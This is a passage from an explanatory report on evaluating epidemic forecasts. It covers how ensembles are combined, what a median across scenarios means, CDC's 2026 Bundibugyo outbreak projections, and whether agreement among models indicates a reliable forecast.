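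Scoring on a log scale gives forecasters no reason to shade their forecasts up or down. Taking logarithms keeps outcomes in the same order, so the median and the 80th percentile correspond to the same outcomes on both scales. A forecaster scored on the median's absolute error should therefore submit the same median in either case.

The main weakness of log error is at low counts, where chance has a larger relative effect. If cases vary purely by chance, a district with 4 expected cases has a standard deviation of 2, or 50% of the expected count, while a district with 400 has a standard deviation of 20, or 5%. Even perfect forecasts will therefore have larger log errors in the smaller district. Bosse and colleagues show that taking square roots instead makes the expected scores about equal when cases vary this way. Logarithms do the same when the standard deviation is proportional to the count,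 which is more realistic when most of the uncertainty comes from the growth rate.

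## What does the median of several models or scenarios mean?

A percentile in a hub's forecast usually comes from a combination of several models, and its meaning depends on how the hub combined them. Two sound methods of combining the same models can give the same median but very different intervals.

### Three ways to combine forecasts

The simplest way to combine the models' forecasts is to average them one percentile at a time. The combined 10th percentile is the mean of all the models' 10th percentiles, and the same goes for the median, the 90th percentile and the rest. A second method takes the median of the models' values at each percentile instead of the mean.

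The third method, pooling, averages probabilities:

pooled probability of a count up to x = sum of the models' probabilities of a count up to x ÷ number of models

The organizer then looks for the count at which this pooled probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%.

Suppose model A's forecast of next week's admissions is a bell curve centered on 100 and model B's is one centered on 200, each with a standard deviation of 10.

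| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 87 | 100 | 113 |
| Model B | 187 | 200 | 213 |
| Averaged percentiles | 137 | 150 | 163 |
| Pooled | 92 | 150 | 208 |

The pooled 10th percentile is 92 because model A gives a 20% chance of a count of 92 or lower, model B gives almost no chance, and the average of the two is 10%.

Both combinations have a median of 150, which is five standard deviations from the center of either model, so both teams consider a count near 150 very unlikely. In the pooled forecast, half the probability lies on each side of 150, but the chance of a count between 120 and 180 is only about 2%. Averaging the percentiles puts that chance above 99%. The resulting forecast no longer shows that the teams disagree, and it places almost all the probability in a range that both consider unlikely.

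The difference comes from what happens to the disagreement. When an organizer averages percentiles, the combined interval is as wide as the models' intervals are on average, however far apart the models are. Pooling adds the disagreement to the uncertainty:

pooled variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

Here that is 100 + 2,500, which gives a standard deviation of about 51 instead of 10.

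If the outcome is 200, the interval score is 397 for the averaged forecast and 117 for the pooled one. If it is 150, the scores are 26 and 117. The averaged forecast scores better only for outcomes between about 128 and 172.

The better method depends on why the models disagree. If two teams are estimating the same growth rate from noisy data, and one errs upward and the other downward, the truth is probably somewhere between them, and averaging makes sense. But if one team expects officials to clear a backlog next week and the other doesn't, the count will be near 100 or near 200, and pooling describes the situation better. In ordinary weeks, if the models' own intervals are already wide enough, pooling will usually make the combined interval too wide because it adds the disagreement between models.

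With only two models, the mean and the median of each percentile are the same. They differ once we add a third model, centered on 110 with the same standard deviation.

| Combination of models centered on 100, 110 and 200 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each percentile | 124 | 137 | 149 |
| Median of each percentile | 97 | 110 | 123 |
| Pooled | 93 | 113 | 205 |

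The median of each percentile stays the same however high the third team's forecast is. This helps if that forecast is a mistake, but hurts if the team has noticed something the others missed. The mean gives an interval that contains none of the three models' medians. Pooling keeps the central estimate close to the two models that agree and gives the high outcome a one-in-three chance.

Pooling also needs full distributions, which the organizer has to estimate from the percentiles in most hub files.

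### A median curve is not an epidemic

Hubs usually combine forecasts for each target week separately, so the resulting curve of medians may not resemble any epidemic that the models predict. This can happen when three models agree that weekly admissions will peak at 500 but disagree about the timing.

| Week | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
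| 2 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The median never rises above 200. It summarizes each week's forecasts fairly, but a manager who reads the curve as a forecast of the peak will prepare for less than half the peak admissions that every model predicts. To forecast the peak, a hub should ask each team for its predicted peak height and combine those numbers.

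### Mean and median in the European COVID-19 hub

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) describes the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The hub first combined the models' forecasts by taking the mean of each percentile. It switched to the median on July 26, 2021, after the organizers noticed that a few highly anomalous forecasts were making the combined intervals extremely wide.

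They later rebuilt the ensemble both ways for the whole year. The table shows each version's interval score relative to the hub's baseline; lower scores are better.

| Horizon | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 1.17 | 0.53 |
| 4 weeks | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

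Sherratt and colleagues conclude that using the median instead of the mean improved forecasts more consistently than anything else they tried. However, the mean was slightly better for cases one week ahead. The median's advantage was largest for deaths at the shortest horizon, where the mean did much worse than the baseline.

Outlying forecasts probably explain most of that failure. When the researchers gave models with better records more weight, the mean's score for deaths one week ahead improved from 1.81 to 0.65, while the median's stayed at 0.61. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, so there is less for weighting to correct.

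A newer analysis of the same hub found a much smaller difference. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built every possible ensemble of each size from the models available for five countries, and got very similar results with the median and the mean. They included only models that supplied complete forecasts for at least half of the study period, which may have removed some of the erratic ones. The median is therefore useful mainly because it limits the damage from bad forecasts when a hub accepts them from anyone. This evidence doesn't show that the median is more accurate when all the models are sound.

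Becker and colleagues also examined how many models an ensemble needs and found that most of the improvement came by the third or fourth model. They then tried selecting the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, with and without extra weight for the best of them. No version consistently beat the unweighted median of all the models. Some small ensembles beat the full one, but nobody could have reliably identified them in advance. They advise organizers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median.

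*Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* notes that ensembles are usually steadier than single models but do not always beat the best one. For West Nile virus in the United States, a historical average did better than the ensemble and most of the individual models.

The median also depends on which models are included. In the three-model example, if the team that forecast 200 entered two more copies of its model, the median would rise from 110 to 200 with no new evidence. Rules such as the US hub's limit of one primary model per team reduce this problem, though two teams can still independently build nearly identical models. Becker and colleagues' data contained neither near-copies nor clearly poor models, so their advice may not hold for a hub with many of either.

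### The middle of several scenarios

The same problem is worse with scenarios, because people choose them for reasons other than likelihood. A planner may include one scenario because a minister asked about it and another because it shows the worst case.

Suppose a report contains three scenarios, with median projections of 200, 300 and 900 admissions, and uses the middle value, 300, as its central projection. A planner then adds a fourth scenario, with a median of 800, to show what would happen if a school closure came a week late. The central projection rises to 550, halfway between 300 and 800, even though nobody has learned anything new about the epidemic.

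The median within one scenario is easier to interpret. If the model is right and the assumptions hold, the outcome is as likely to be above it as below it. The middle value across scenarios has no such meaning unless someone has said how likely each scenario is. With those probabilities, the planner can pool the scenarios into a forecast:

probability of a count up to x = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × probability of a count up to x in that scenario)

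Suppose the first three scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, and their ranges don't overlap. The first two account for 60%, so the forecast median falls within the second scenario's range, somewhat above 300. If the planner splits the third scenario into two versions, at 800 and 900, they must share its 40%, so the forecast median doesn't change.

Taking the median of the scenarios without stating their probabilities treats them as equally likely. In the example, this gave the high outcomes a probability of one third at first and one half after the addition. Few planners would defend either number. A scenario report that doesn't give probabilities should not include a central line.

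### Separating wrong assumptions from a wrong model

A scenario projection can be wrong because the assumed conditions did not occur or because the model misjudged what would follow from them. To separate the two, a checker can rerun the original model with the conditions that did occur, a test that Washington and Meltzer approximated for Liberia. On the log scale, the two errors then add up:

total log error = ln(original projection ÷ rerun projection) + ln(rerun projection ÷ observed count)

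The first term is the error from the assumptions and the second is the error from the model. Suppose a team assumed that 70% of patients would be isolated and projected 1,000 cases, but only 50% were isolated and 2,000 cases occurred. Rerunning the archived model with 50% isolation gives 1,800 cases, 10% below the outcome. The total log error is −0.69, of which −0.59 comes from the assumption and −0.11 from the model.

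The checker has to measure the condition independently of the case counts, which Washington and Meltzer did not do.

Reruns are often impractical when many teams take part. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) used a simpler method in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*. Since December 2020, the hub had asked several teams to project the epidemic months ahead under shared scenarios, each with assumptions about factors such as vaccine uptake and the spread of new variants. The evaluators compared these assumptions with what happened, so that they could judge the models on the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions had stayed close to reality.

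The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unanticipated variant invalidated them. While the scenarios' assumptions held, the combined projections' intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes. The hub combined the models' projections using a form of pooling that preserved the differences between them, and the combination was more reliable than any single model.

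This result supports the models more than it supports relying on the projections. Someone planning from a new set of scenarios doesn't know whether the assumptions will hold for 10 weeks or 30. An evaluation should therefore give scores for all weeks as well as for the weeks when the assumptions held. It should select those weeks based on vaccination and variants, never on how close the projected counts came to the observed ones.

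### CDC's isolation scenarios for the Bundibugyo outbreak

CDC's projection of June 5, 2026 shows how hard this separation can be during an outbreak. Mooring and colleagues simulated the outbreak one infection at a time, starting from a single person infected by an animal. They kept 500 simulated outbreaks that had reached an assumed number of deaths by May 24. The DRC had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths by then, so they repeated the simulation for 50, 100 and 200 deaths. In the simulations, a fixed share of people with symptoms entered isolation from May 24 onward, after two days on average, and infected nobody after that.

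The table shows the share of simulations in each range of total cases by August 22, for the version that started from 50 deaths. Mooring and colleagues did not give the full split for 50% isolation in their text. The figure for 95% isolation comes from ECDC's summary.

| Patients isolated | Under 10,000 cases | 10,000–19,999 cases | 20,000 cases or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 20% | 65% |
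| 50% | – | – | 17% |
| 70% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 65% is the probability of a very large outbreak if only 20% of patients were isolated and nothing else changed. The report did not include a probability for 20% isolation, so the 65% isn't CDC's overall probability of a very large outbreak. Averaging the last column gives 21%, which would be a forecast only if all four isolation levels were equally likely. CDC included the 95% isolation level to find a lower limit for transmission, so there is no reason to give it a quarter of the probability.

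The share of simulations with at least 10,000 cases also depended on the starting point. At 70% isolation, it was 6% when the model started from 50 deaths and 42% when it started from 200.

On June 17, ECDC criticized the projection for using a high basic reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune and no control measures are in place. CDC's median was 2.51. An analysis of the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak in the DRC had estimated 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 2.02. ECDC also noted that the model left out people's efforts to avoid infection, and that such methods may overestimate cases over longer periods. But the epiforecasts group's range for the current outbreak, 1.29 to 3.06, included CDC's value.

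The choice matters because it determines how much isolation would stop the outbreak from growing. Ignoring infections that occur before isolation:

share that must be isolated = 1 − 1 ÷ reproduction number

This gives 60% for CDC's value and 27% for the 2012 estimate. With the 2012 estimate, the 50% scenario would have described a shrinking outbreak. The data available in May were not enough to determine which value was right. Mooring and colleagues report that fitting the model to the death counts barely changed the reproduction number from the value they had set, so the projected growth was based mostly on evidence from earlier outbreaks.

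ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that the DRC had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases by August 22. This official count includes only confirmed cases, while the model's totals include every simulated case, whether or not a laboratory would have found it. The apparently good result for the 70% scenario and poor one for the 20% scenario may partly reflect this difference.

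The true total was above 10,000 if laboratories confirmed fewer than 55% of cases, and above 20,000 if they confirmed fewer than 28%. In July, WHO warned that the true scale could be "at least two to four times" the reported number (Xinhua, *DR Congo Ebola cases top 2,000 amid WHO warning of hidden toll*, 2026). Applied to the August count, that gives about 11,000 to 22,000 cases. The multiple may have changed by then, but the possible totals span more than one column of the table.

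Deaths are more informative than cases, because any missed deaths would make the true total even higher than the confirmed one. The DRC had confirmed 2,642 deaths by August 22. With 70% isolation and 50 deaths at the start, 90% of simulations had fewer than 2,000 deaths. With 100 deaths at the start, 73% did. The death count is therefore evidence against the more hopeful versions of the projection, even though the confirmed case count seems to favor them.

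It doesn't show what was wrong with those versions. Compared with what they assumed, fewer patients may have been isolated, more people may have died before May 24, or the virus may have spread faster. The best evidence concerns isolation. In a mid-July WHO report cited by Xinhua, nearly 68% of 205 recent confirmed deaths had occurred outside treatment facilities. Around 80% of newly confirmed patients had not been on any list of contacts. According to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola cases amount to 2,905 as vaccine enters human trial* (2026), the DRC's prime minister said many patients reached health facilities only after developing severe symptoms. These findings are hard to reconcile with the assumption that 70% of patients entered isolation after an average of two days.

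But none of these figures is a measured isolation rate. Deaths overrepresent patients who received care late or not at all, so the share of all patients who were isolated could be higher than the share of deaths in treatment facilities. A fair check would need an estimate of the isolation rate, a rerun of the model at that rate, and an estimate of total infections to compare with the result. Without these, the case count can't show whether CDC's model was right. The projection would have been easier to check if it had also included confirmed cases, under a stated assumption about the share that laboratories would detect.

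### The August preprint's totals for January 2027

The August preprint whose Gompertz curve underestimated the July count also projected the outbreak to January 14, 2027. This projection is much easier to compare with official counts. The preprint defined a confirmed case as a person with a positive genetic test from the national reference laboratory or its authorized mobile units. It took its counts from the DRC's emergency operations center, which WHO also names as its source. WHO's total for the DRC includes two patients treated in Germany, which makes no practical difference, and excludes cases recorded by Uganda and France. Unreported infections don't affect the comparison because both totals include only confirmed cases.

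The preprint had three main scenarios. A logistic curve, which levels off quickly, represented rapid containment. The Gompertz curve represented a slower decline in growth. The third scenario kept new cases at 47.6 a day, the average for the first half of July. Two further versions of the Gompertz scenario lowered or raised the curve's growth rate and final size by 30%.

| Scenario | Total after one month | Total on January 14, 2027 | First count above the January total |
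|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment | 2,535 | 2,624 | 2,905 (July 22) |
| Improved control (Gompertz −30%) | 1,525 | 2,701 | 2,905 (July 22) |
| Slowing growth (Gompertz) | 3,031 | 3,942 | 4,665 (August 12) |
| Resurgence (Gompertz +30%) | 4,567 | 5,139 | 5,514 (August 22) |
| Constant incidence | 3,502 | 10,839 | 11,376 (November 14) |

The last column uses only the counts cited here, so the total may have passed some of these values a little earlier than shown. By August 26, when WHO reported 5,794 confirmed cases, the outbreak had exceeded four of the five January totals. It had passed the totals for the two main scenarios with slowing growth before the preprint appeared on August 18.

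The row for the improved-control scenario could have been rejected without any new data. It gave 1,525 cumulative cases for a month after July 14, but the DRC had already confirmed 2,073 by July 14. Better control can slow the growth of a cumulative total but can't reduce the total. Before scoring any projection, a checker should confirm that the projection starts from the latest known count.

The median of the three main totals is 3,942, as is the median of all five. By December 2, WHO's count was 12,550, more than three times as high. The preprint presented its projections as conditional planning scenarios rather than as forecasts, and warned that the Gompertz total was not an upper limit. But a reader who took the median scenario as the most likely one would have greatly underestimated the count.

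The Gompertz total had a 95% interval of 3,519 to 4,668, and a second, Bayesian fit of the same kind of curve gave 1,948 to 2,839, which doesn't overlap with the first. Each interval described the uncertainty within one fitting method, assuming that growth would keep slowing. Pooling them would have produced a wider range, but all of it would still have been far too low.

The constant-incidence scenario came closest. It assumes the same increase each day, so its total is easy to calculate for any date. August 26 was 43 days after July 14, so the projected total for that day is 2,073 + 43 × 47.6, or about 4,120.

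| Date | Constant-incidence total | Confirmed total | Error in total | Error in new cases since July 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12 | 3,453 | 4,665 | −26% | −47% |
| August 26 | 4,120 | 5,794 | −29% | −45% |
| December 2 | 8,785 | 12,550 | −30% | −36% |

Part of the shortfall came from the database merger of July 22. TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) gives 2,536 confirmed cases for July 21. The total after the merger was 2,905. Xinhua reports that 97 of the additional cases were new that day, so the merger added about 272 older ones. Even if all of these older cases occurred before July 14 and belonged in the starting count, the projection for August 26 would still have been 24% too low.

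Most of the error therefore came from the assumption of 47.6 cases a day. In the last full reporting week of July, WHO counted 567 new cases, or 81 a day. The projection for this scenario is just the assumed daily number multiplied by the number of days, so the model has almost no other part that could cause error.

The other scenarios can't be judged as clearly. In the preprint, "rapid containment" means only that cases follow a logistic curve, and it isn't based on an isolation rate or a number of treatment beds. A checker can say that containment didn't happen, but can't test whether the model would have been right if it had. CDC's scenarios were better in this respect, because investigators could in principle measure the share of patients isolated.

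The preprint also describes a curve that grows at a constant percentage rate, but leaves it out of the projections because it gave unrealistic totals over six months. The curve would have done well for the first six weeks. In the last interval before July 14, the cumulative total was growing by about 2.4% a day. Continuing at that rate gives about 5,800 cases on August 26, within 1% of the count. By December 2, the same rate gives more than 60,000 cases, about five times the number confirmed.

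## Does agreement among models mean that a forecast is reliable?

In simulated outbreaks, close agreement among an ensemble's models has been associated with small forecast errors. In real epidemics, agreement is weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable, because models that rely on the same incomplete data or the same assumption can all be wrong together.

### Measuring spread

Spread is how far the members of an ensemble lie from one another on the forecast date. A common measure is the standard deviation of their medians:

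spread = √(average squared distance of the members' medians from their mean)

Weather forecasters use the same formula, as in *DEF* (2025), which presents a way of generating weather ensembles. Dividing the spread by the mean makes it possible to compare a week of 50 admissions with a week of 5,000:

coefficient of variation = spread ÷ mean of the members' medians

Suppose five models forecast next week's admissions, each as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The table shows their medians on two dates and the 80% intervals that two of the combination methods described earlier would produce.

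| Date | Members' medians | Spread | Coefficient of variation | Interval from the median of each percentile | Pooled interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged | 220, 225, 230, 235, 240 | 7 | 3% | 204–256 | 203–257 |
| Divergent | 150, 190, 230, 270, 310 | 57 | 25% | 204–256 | 149–311 |

The spread among the models' medians is separate from each model's own uncertainty, which is the same on both dates. On the divergent date, each model's 80% interval extends about 26 admissions on either side of its median, but the highest and lowest medians are 160 admissions apart. *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions* recommends stating clearly whether a summary range includes the uncertainty within models or the differences between them.

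The variance of a pooled forecast is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. This is 400 + 50 = 450 on the date when the members' means are close together and 400 + 3,200 = 3,600 on the date when they are far apart. Disagreement among the members accounts for 11% of the total variance on the first date and 89% on the second.

A hub that takes the median of each percentile would publish the same interval on both dates, so the member models' forecasts are worth looking at separately.

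### Why disagreement can be a warning

Models tend to diverge when the data are compatible with several futures. If admissions have grown by 20% a week for a month, most methods will forecast roughly another 20%. If growth has just slowed, some models may extend the earlier trend, as if the slowdown were noise, while others may forecast a peak. Nobody can tell yet which is right, so any central estimate is more likely to be far off.

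Srivastava, Singh and Lee (2022), in *Shape-based Evaluation of Epidemic Forecasts*, compared each model's forecasts for the next four weeks in the US COVID-19 hub's data with six standard shapes, such as a surge or a steady decrease. The models often agreed on the trend even when their numbers differed, but they agreed less when the trend was changing. Forecasts of the trend were better when the models agreed more.

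The hub's combined forecast was sometimes inaccurate even when the models agreed. Srivastava and colleagues measured both agreement and accuracy on scales from −1 to 1. Agreement was above 0.25 in about 60% of the cases they examined, but the hub ensemble's worst accuracy score in those cases was about −1, the lowest possible. When they averaged the shapes of the forecasts instead of the counts, the worst score was about 0.25. The individual models may therefore have contained information about the trend that was lost when the hub combined their numbers.

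*Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2012) compared spread with accuracy in retrospective forecasts of seven earlier seasons, and used the relation to assign a confidence level to its current forecast. Accuracy generally improved as spread fell, but below a certain level of spread, closer agreement brought little further improvement.

Weather forecasters, who have much longer experience with ensembles, call the link between an ensemble's spread and its error the spread–skill relationship. They check whether the spread rises and falls with the error and whether it is similar in size to the error. An ensemble can pass the first check and fail the second. In *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), the spread of a 16-member rainfall forecast grew at longer lead times but stayed at only about 43% of the typical error. The paper describes such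 narrow ensembles as common in radar-based rain forecasting. If the errors followed a bell curve, 80% intervals based on that spread alone would contain only about 42% of outcomes.

A 10% spread among models' epidemic forecasts does not mean that the error will be about 10%. Forecasters need a record of past forecasts to learn how large the errors usually are at that level of spread.

### The test on synthetic outbreaks

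Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested whether disagreement among models predicts the ensemble's error. They used Covasim, a program that simulates individual people, to create 324 outbreaks of respiratory disease in a population of one million, one for each combination of 81 sets of disease characteristics and four mobility patterns. One of the mobility patterns included sudden lockdowns. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days later. The simplest model repeated the past week's average, and the most complex ones simulated transmission.

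For each forecast date, the coefficient of variation of the 14 central forecasts was compared with the percentage error of their median. The error was small when the models agreed closely, and larger on average when they disagreed, though it then ranged from small to very large. The correlation between the coefficient of variation and the error was 0.51, excluding dates with a coefficient of variation above 2.

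Béchade and colleagues calculated that the correlation of 0.51 could not have been much above 0.6 in their data even if the ensemble had been unbiased. Spread can at best show how large errors usually are, not how large the next one will be. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10% on half of all dates and 40% on the rest, and the spread matched these values exactly, the correlation between spread and the size of the error would still be only about 0.56. In a random pair of dates, one from each group, the low-spread date would have the larger error about 16% of the time.

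Epidemic phase or small counts may explain part of the correlation between model disagreement and forecast error. Models may disagree more during fast growth, when errors are also larger, and the correlation pools data from all phases. The researchers left out dates with fewer than 10 patients in hospital, but a difference of a few patients is still a large percentage when there are only 20.

The simulations also gave the models complete, undelayed data, which removed one of the main reasons that real models go wrong together. The researchers say the relation needs more validation before anyone uses it to assign confidence to forecasts in practice.

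The study also compared six ways of combining the models. A new adaptive ensemble estimated how fast the disease was spreading, chose the five models that had ranked best under similar conditions, and gave the higher-ranked ones more weight. It ranked best overall by weighted interval score on the synthetic outbreaks, and the median ensemble ranked nearly as well.

The researchers then tried the ensembles on COVID-19 hospital data for 2020 from Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States. For Sweden, the adaptive ensemble's average score was slightly better, at 73.8 compared with 77.4 for the median. Over all five countries, the median did better, and the adaptive ensemble beat it in only 27% of one-week forecasts and 40% of two-week forecasts. The two ensembles' average percentage errors were almost the same at one week (15% and 14%), but at two weeks the adaptive ensemble's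 was 56% and the median's was 27%.

These comparisons used the number of patients in hospital, which usually changes more slowly than the number of new admissions. The correlation between spread and error comes only from the synthetic outbreaks, so the Swedish data don't confirm it.

### How models come to be wrong together

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured how similar different models' errors were in the US COVID-19 hub. For one-week case forecasts between July 2020 and December 2022, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within clusters was 0.82. They attribute the similarity mainly to modelers using a small set of methods and the same surveillance data.

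A short calculation shows why shared errors make agreement misleading. Suppose the models have no average bias, their errors are equally large, and every pair of models has the same error correlation. Then:

typical error of ensemble mean = one model's typical error × √(correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ number of models)

typical spread = one model's typical error × √((1 − correlation) × (1 − 1 ÷ number of models))

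The table applies this to ten models, each with a typical error of 50 admissions.

| Correlation between models' errors | Typical spread | Typical error of the ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 48 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, their forecasts move closer together and the mean forecast becomes less accurate. At a correlation of 0.9, the spread among the forecasts is less than a third of the mean's typical error. Adding more models of the same kind helps little. At a correlation of 0.6, the mean of even a thousand models would have a typical error of about 39.

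The correlation of 0.60 could arise even if the modelers didn't copy one another, because every model's error is its forecast minus the same observed count. An unforeseeable event, such as a laboratory closure, therefore gives all the models a similar error. The correlation also uses errors in counts, so the largest surges affect it most. Whatever the cause, the spread among the models' forecasts does not include the error that all the models share.

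An assumption that every model shares can have the same effect. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, simulated a year-long outbreak among 1,000 people, using several models with different transmission rates. When none of the models allowed immunity to wane, each could project at most 1,000 infections, since nobody could catch the disease twice. When immunity did wane, outbreaks that persisted produced 1,500 to 2,000 infections. If immunity wanes in reality, models that all omit waning will agree on a range that excludes these outcomes.

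Real forecasts have also agreed and been wrong. In early January 2021, human forecasters, a transmission model and an ensemble all predicted that German COVID-19 deaths would start to fall two to three weeks earlier than they did.

Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to reward models whose errors differ from the rest, even if those models are somewhat less accurate alone. This should help in theory, but in the European COVID-19 hub, Becker and colleagues found that ensembles mixing mechanistic and statistical models did not clearly outperform ensembles of a single type. Ensembles whose members' forecasts were further apart did not clearly do better either. This suggests that combining different types of model is not enough to make their errors independent. Because the comparison is between different ensembles, it doesn't show whether one ensemble does worse on dates when its members diverge.

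*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The study combined ten models, from transmission models to simple trend lines, to forecast three US COVID-19 waves. On average, the 95% intervals still contained fewer than 95% of outcomes. Data revisions can't explain this, because the study used the finalized case series throughout.

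### Why scenarios coincide at first

Scenarios can also agree because it is too early for them to differ. An intervention that starts today affects only infections from today onward, but next week's admissions come mostly from infections that have already happened. One model in Béchade and colleagues' study assumes a 21-day delay between infection and hospital admission, so in that model a lockdown that starts today has no effect on admissions for three weeks.

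Suppose a region has 200 hospital admissions a week, growing by 20% a week, and patients enter hospital two weeks after infection. In one scenario, new infections keep growing at that rate. In the other, restrictions start now, and new infections immediately begin falling by 20% a week.

| Weeks ahead | Admissions without restrictions | Admissions with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
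| 2 | 288 | 288 |
| 3 | 346 | 230 |
| 4 | 415 | 184 |

If 240 admissions occur in the first week, both scenarios look accurate, but the count is no evidence about whether the restrictions are working. It supports only the starting level and recent growth that the scenarios share. Real delays vary from patient to patient, so the scenarios would start to diverge slightly earlier than in the table, but the difference after one week would usually be too small to detect.

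The simulations with waning immunity show the same thing over a longer period. The models predicted similar heights for the first peak whether or not immunity waned, because the peak came before many people had lost their immunity. An accurate forecast of that peak would therefore have been almost no help in learning about reinfection.

### Four combinations of spread and outcome

The five-model example can show how to read agreement and disagreement once the observed count arrives. The ensemble median is 230 in every row.

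| Case | Members' medians | Observed admissions | Log error | Inside the pooled 80% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged and right | 220–240 | 235 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Converged and wrong | 220–240 | 330 | −0.36 | No |
| Divergent, outcome inside | 150–310 | 290 | −0.23 | Yes |
| Divergent, outcome outside | 150–310 | 400 | −0.55 | No |

When the models agree and are right, the data may have left little room for doubt, or the models may share an assumption that happened to hold that week. One success isn't enough to tell which, since five copies of a single model would also have agreed and been right.

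When models agree on a forecast that turns out wrong, the first thing to check is which data and assumptions they shared. If the latest count used by all five was missing a third of admissions, the fault was in the data. If the count was complete, the models probably shared a wrong assumption about growth or didn't account for an event such as a cleared backlog. The outcome here is almost five standard deviations from the center of the pooled forecast, so the individual models' prediction intervals were also far too narrow.

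When the models diverge and the outcome falls inside the interval, the spread was a useful warning. The median was 21% too low, but the pooled interval contained the outcome. The narrower interval built from the median of each percentile, 204 to 256, missed it. The models that forecast 270 and 310 came closest, but this is not a good reason to trust them more, because with medians spaced 40 admissions apart, some model will be within 20 of any outcome between 130 and 330.

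In the last case, the spread correctly indicated that the forecast was uncertain, but no model predicted what happened. Spread reflects only the possibilities that the modelers built in. It also doesn't indicate which way a forecast will miss. The medians fell on both sides of 230, but the count was far above all of them.

Disagreement among models doesn't always make a forecast unreliable either. Suppose 13 models forecast 100 admissions and one forecasts 300 because of a coding error. The coefficient of variation is 45%, but the median is still 100 and may be sound. A checker can recalculate the spread leaving out one model at a time, or use the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the members' medians, which is zero here. An outlying model may still be right, so its team should get a chance to explain the forecast before anyone dismisses it.

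Software can also create false agreement. In Béchade and colleagues' study, a model whose calculation failed gave the average of the past week instead. If several models failed on the same date, their identical forecasts would have reduced the spread.

### Testing spread on a real record

Forecast hubs keep each member's forecasts, so a checker can test whether spread has been a useful warning in a real epidemic. For each past forecast date, the checker calculates the spread of the medians that teams submitted at the time. The standard deviation of their logarithms is a good measure because it is on the same scale as the log error. The checker then divides the dates into low-spread and high-spread groups and compares the two groups on the average size of the log error and the coverage of the 80% intervals.

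The checker should use the same models on every date, as far as possible. Otherwise the spread may rise just because an unusual team submitted a forecast that week. The checker should also use a single horizon, since both spread and error usually grow with the horizon.

The comparison has to account for epidemic phase. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, models that assume a growth rate tended to improve the ensemble while a wave was rising or falling, and models that assume a flat line or a simple trend could help when counts were more erratic. The spread and error of the same set of models may therefore change from phase to phase.

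The following table uses invented data for 60 dates to show how the phase of an epidemic can mislead. Each cell gives the number of dates and the average size of the log error.

| Phase on the forecast date | High spread | Low spread |
|---|---|---|
| Changing quickly | 15 dates, 0.30 | 5 dates, 0.30 |
| Stable | 15 dates, 0.10 | 25 dates, 0.10 |
| All dates | 30 dates, 0.20 | 30 dates, 0.13 |

Over all dates, errors were about 50% larger when the spread among models was high, but within each phase of the epidemic, errors were the same size whether the spread was high or low. Anyone who already knew from recent counts that the epidemic was changing quickly would have learned nothing more about the likely error from the spread. As with any grouping of forecasts, the checker must define the phase using only counts available on the forecast date.

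If errors grow with spread but coverage stays near 80% on both low-spread and high-spread dates, the published intervals already widen enough when the models disagree. If coverage drops on high-spread dates, the intervals are too narrow, and the hub could use the spread, which is known when the forecast is made, to widen them. If coverage is poor when spread is low, the models probably share errors, and their agreement is not a good reason to trust the forecast.

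A record of this size can detect only large differences. If each group has 30 independent forecasts and a true coverage of 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so observed coverage of 85% in one group and 70% in the other could easily be due to chance. As with bias and coverage, adding seasons would help more than adding regions.

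## How well have forecasts one week ahead performed?

One week ahead, the better epidemic forecasts have usually beaten a forecast of no change, but the observed counts have often fallen outside their prediction intervals when counts were rising or falling quickly. There is less evidence about one-week forecasts alone than the number of published evaluations suggests, because many evaluations average the scores for one to four weeks ahead. Such an average can be poor even when the one-week forecasts were good.

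### Flu admissions in the United States, 2025–26

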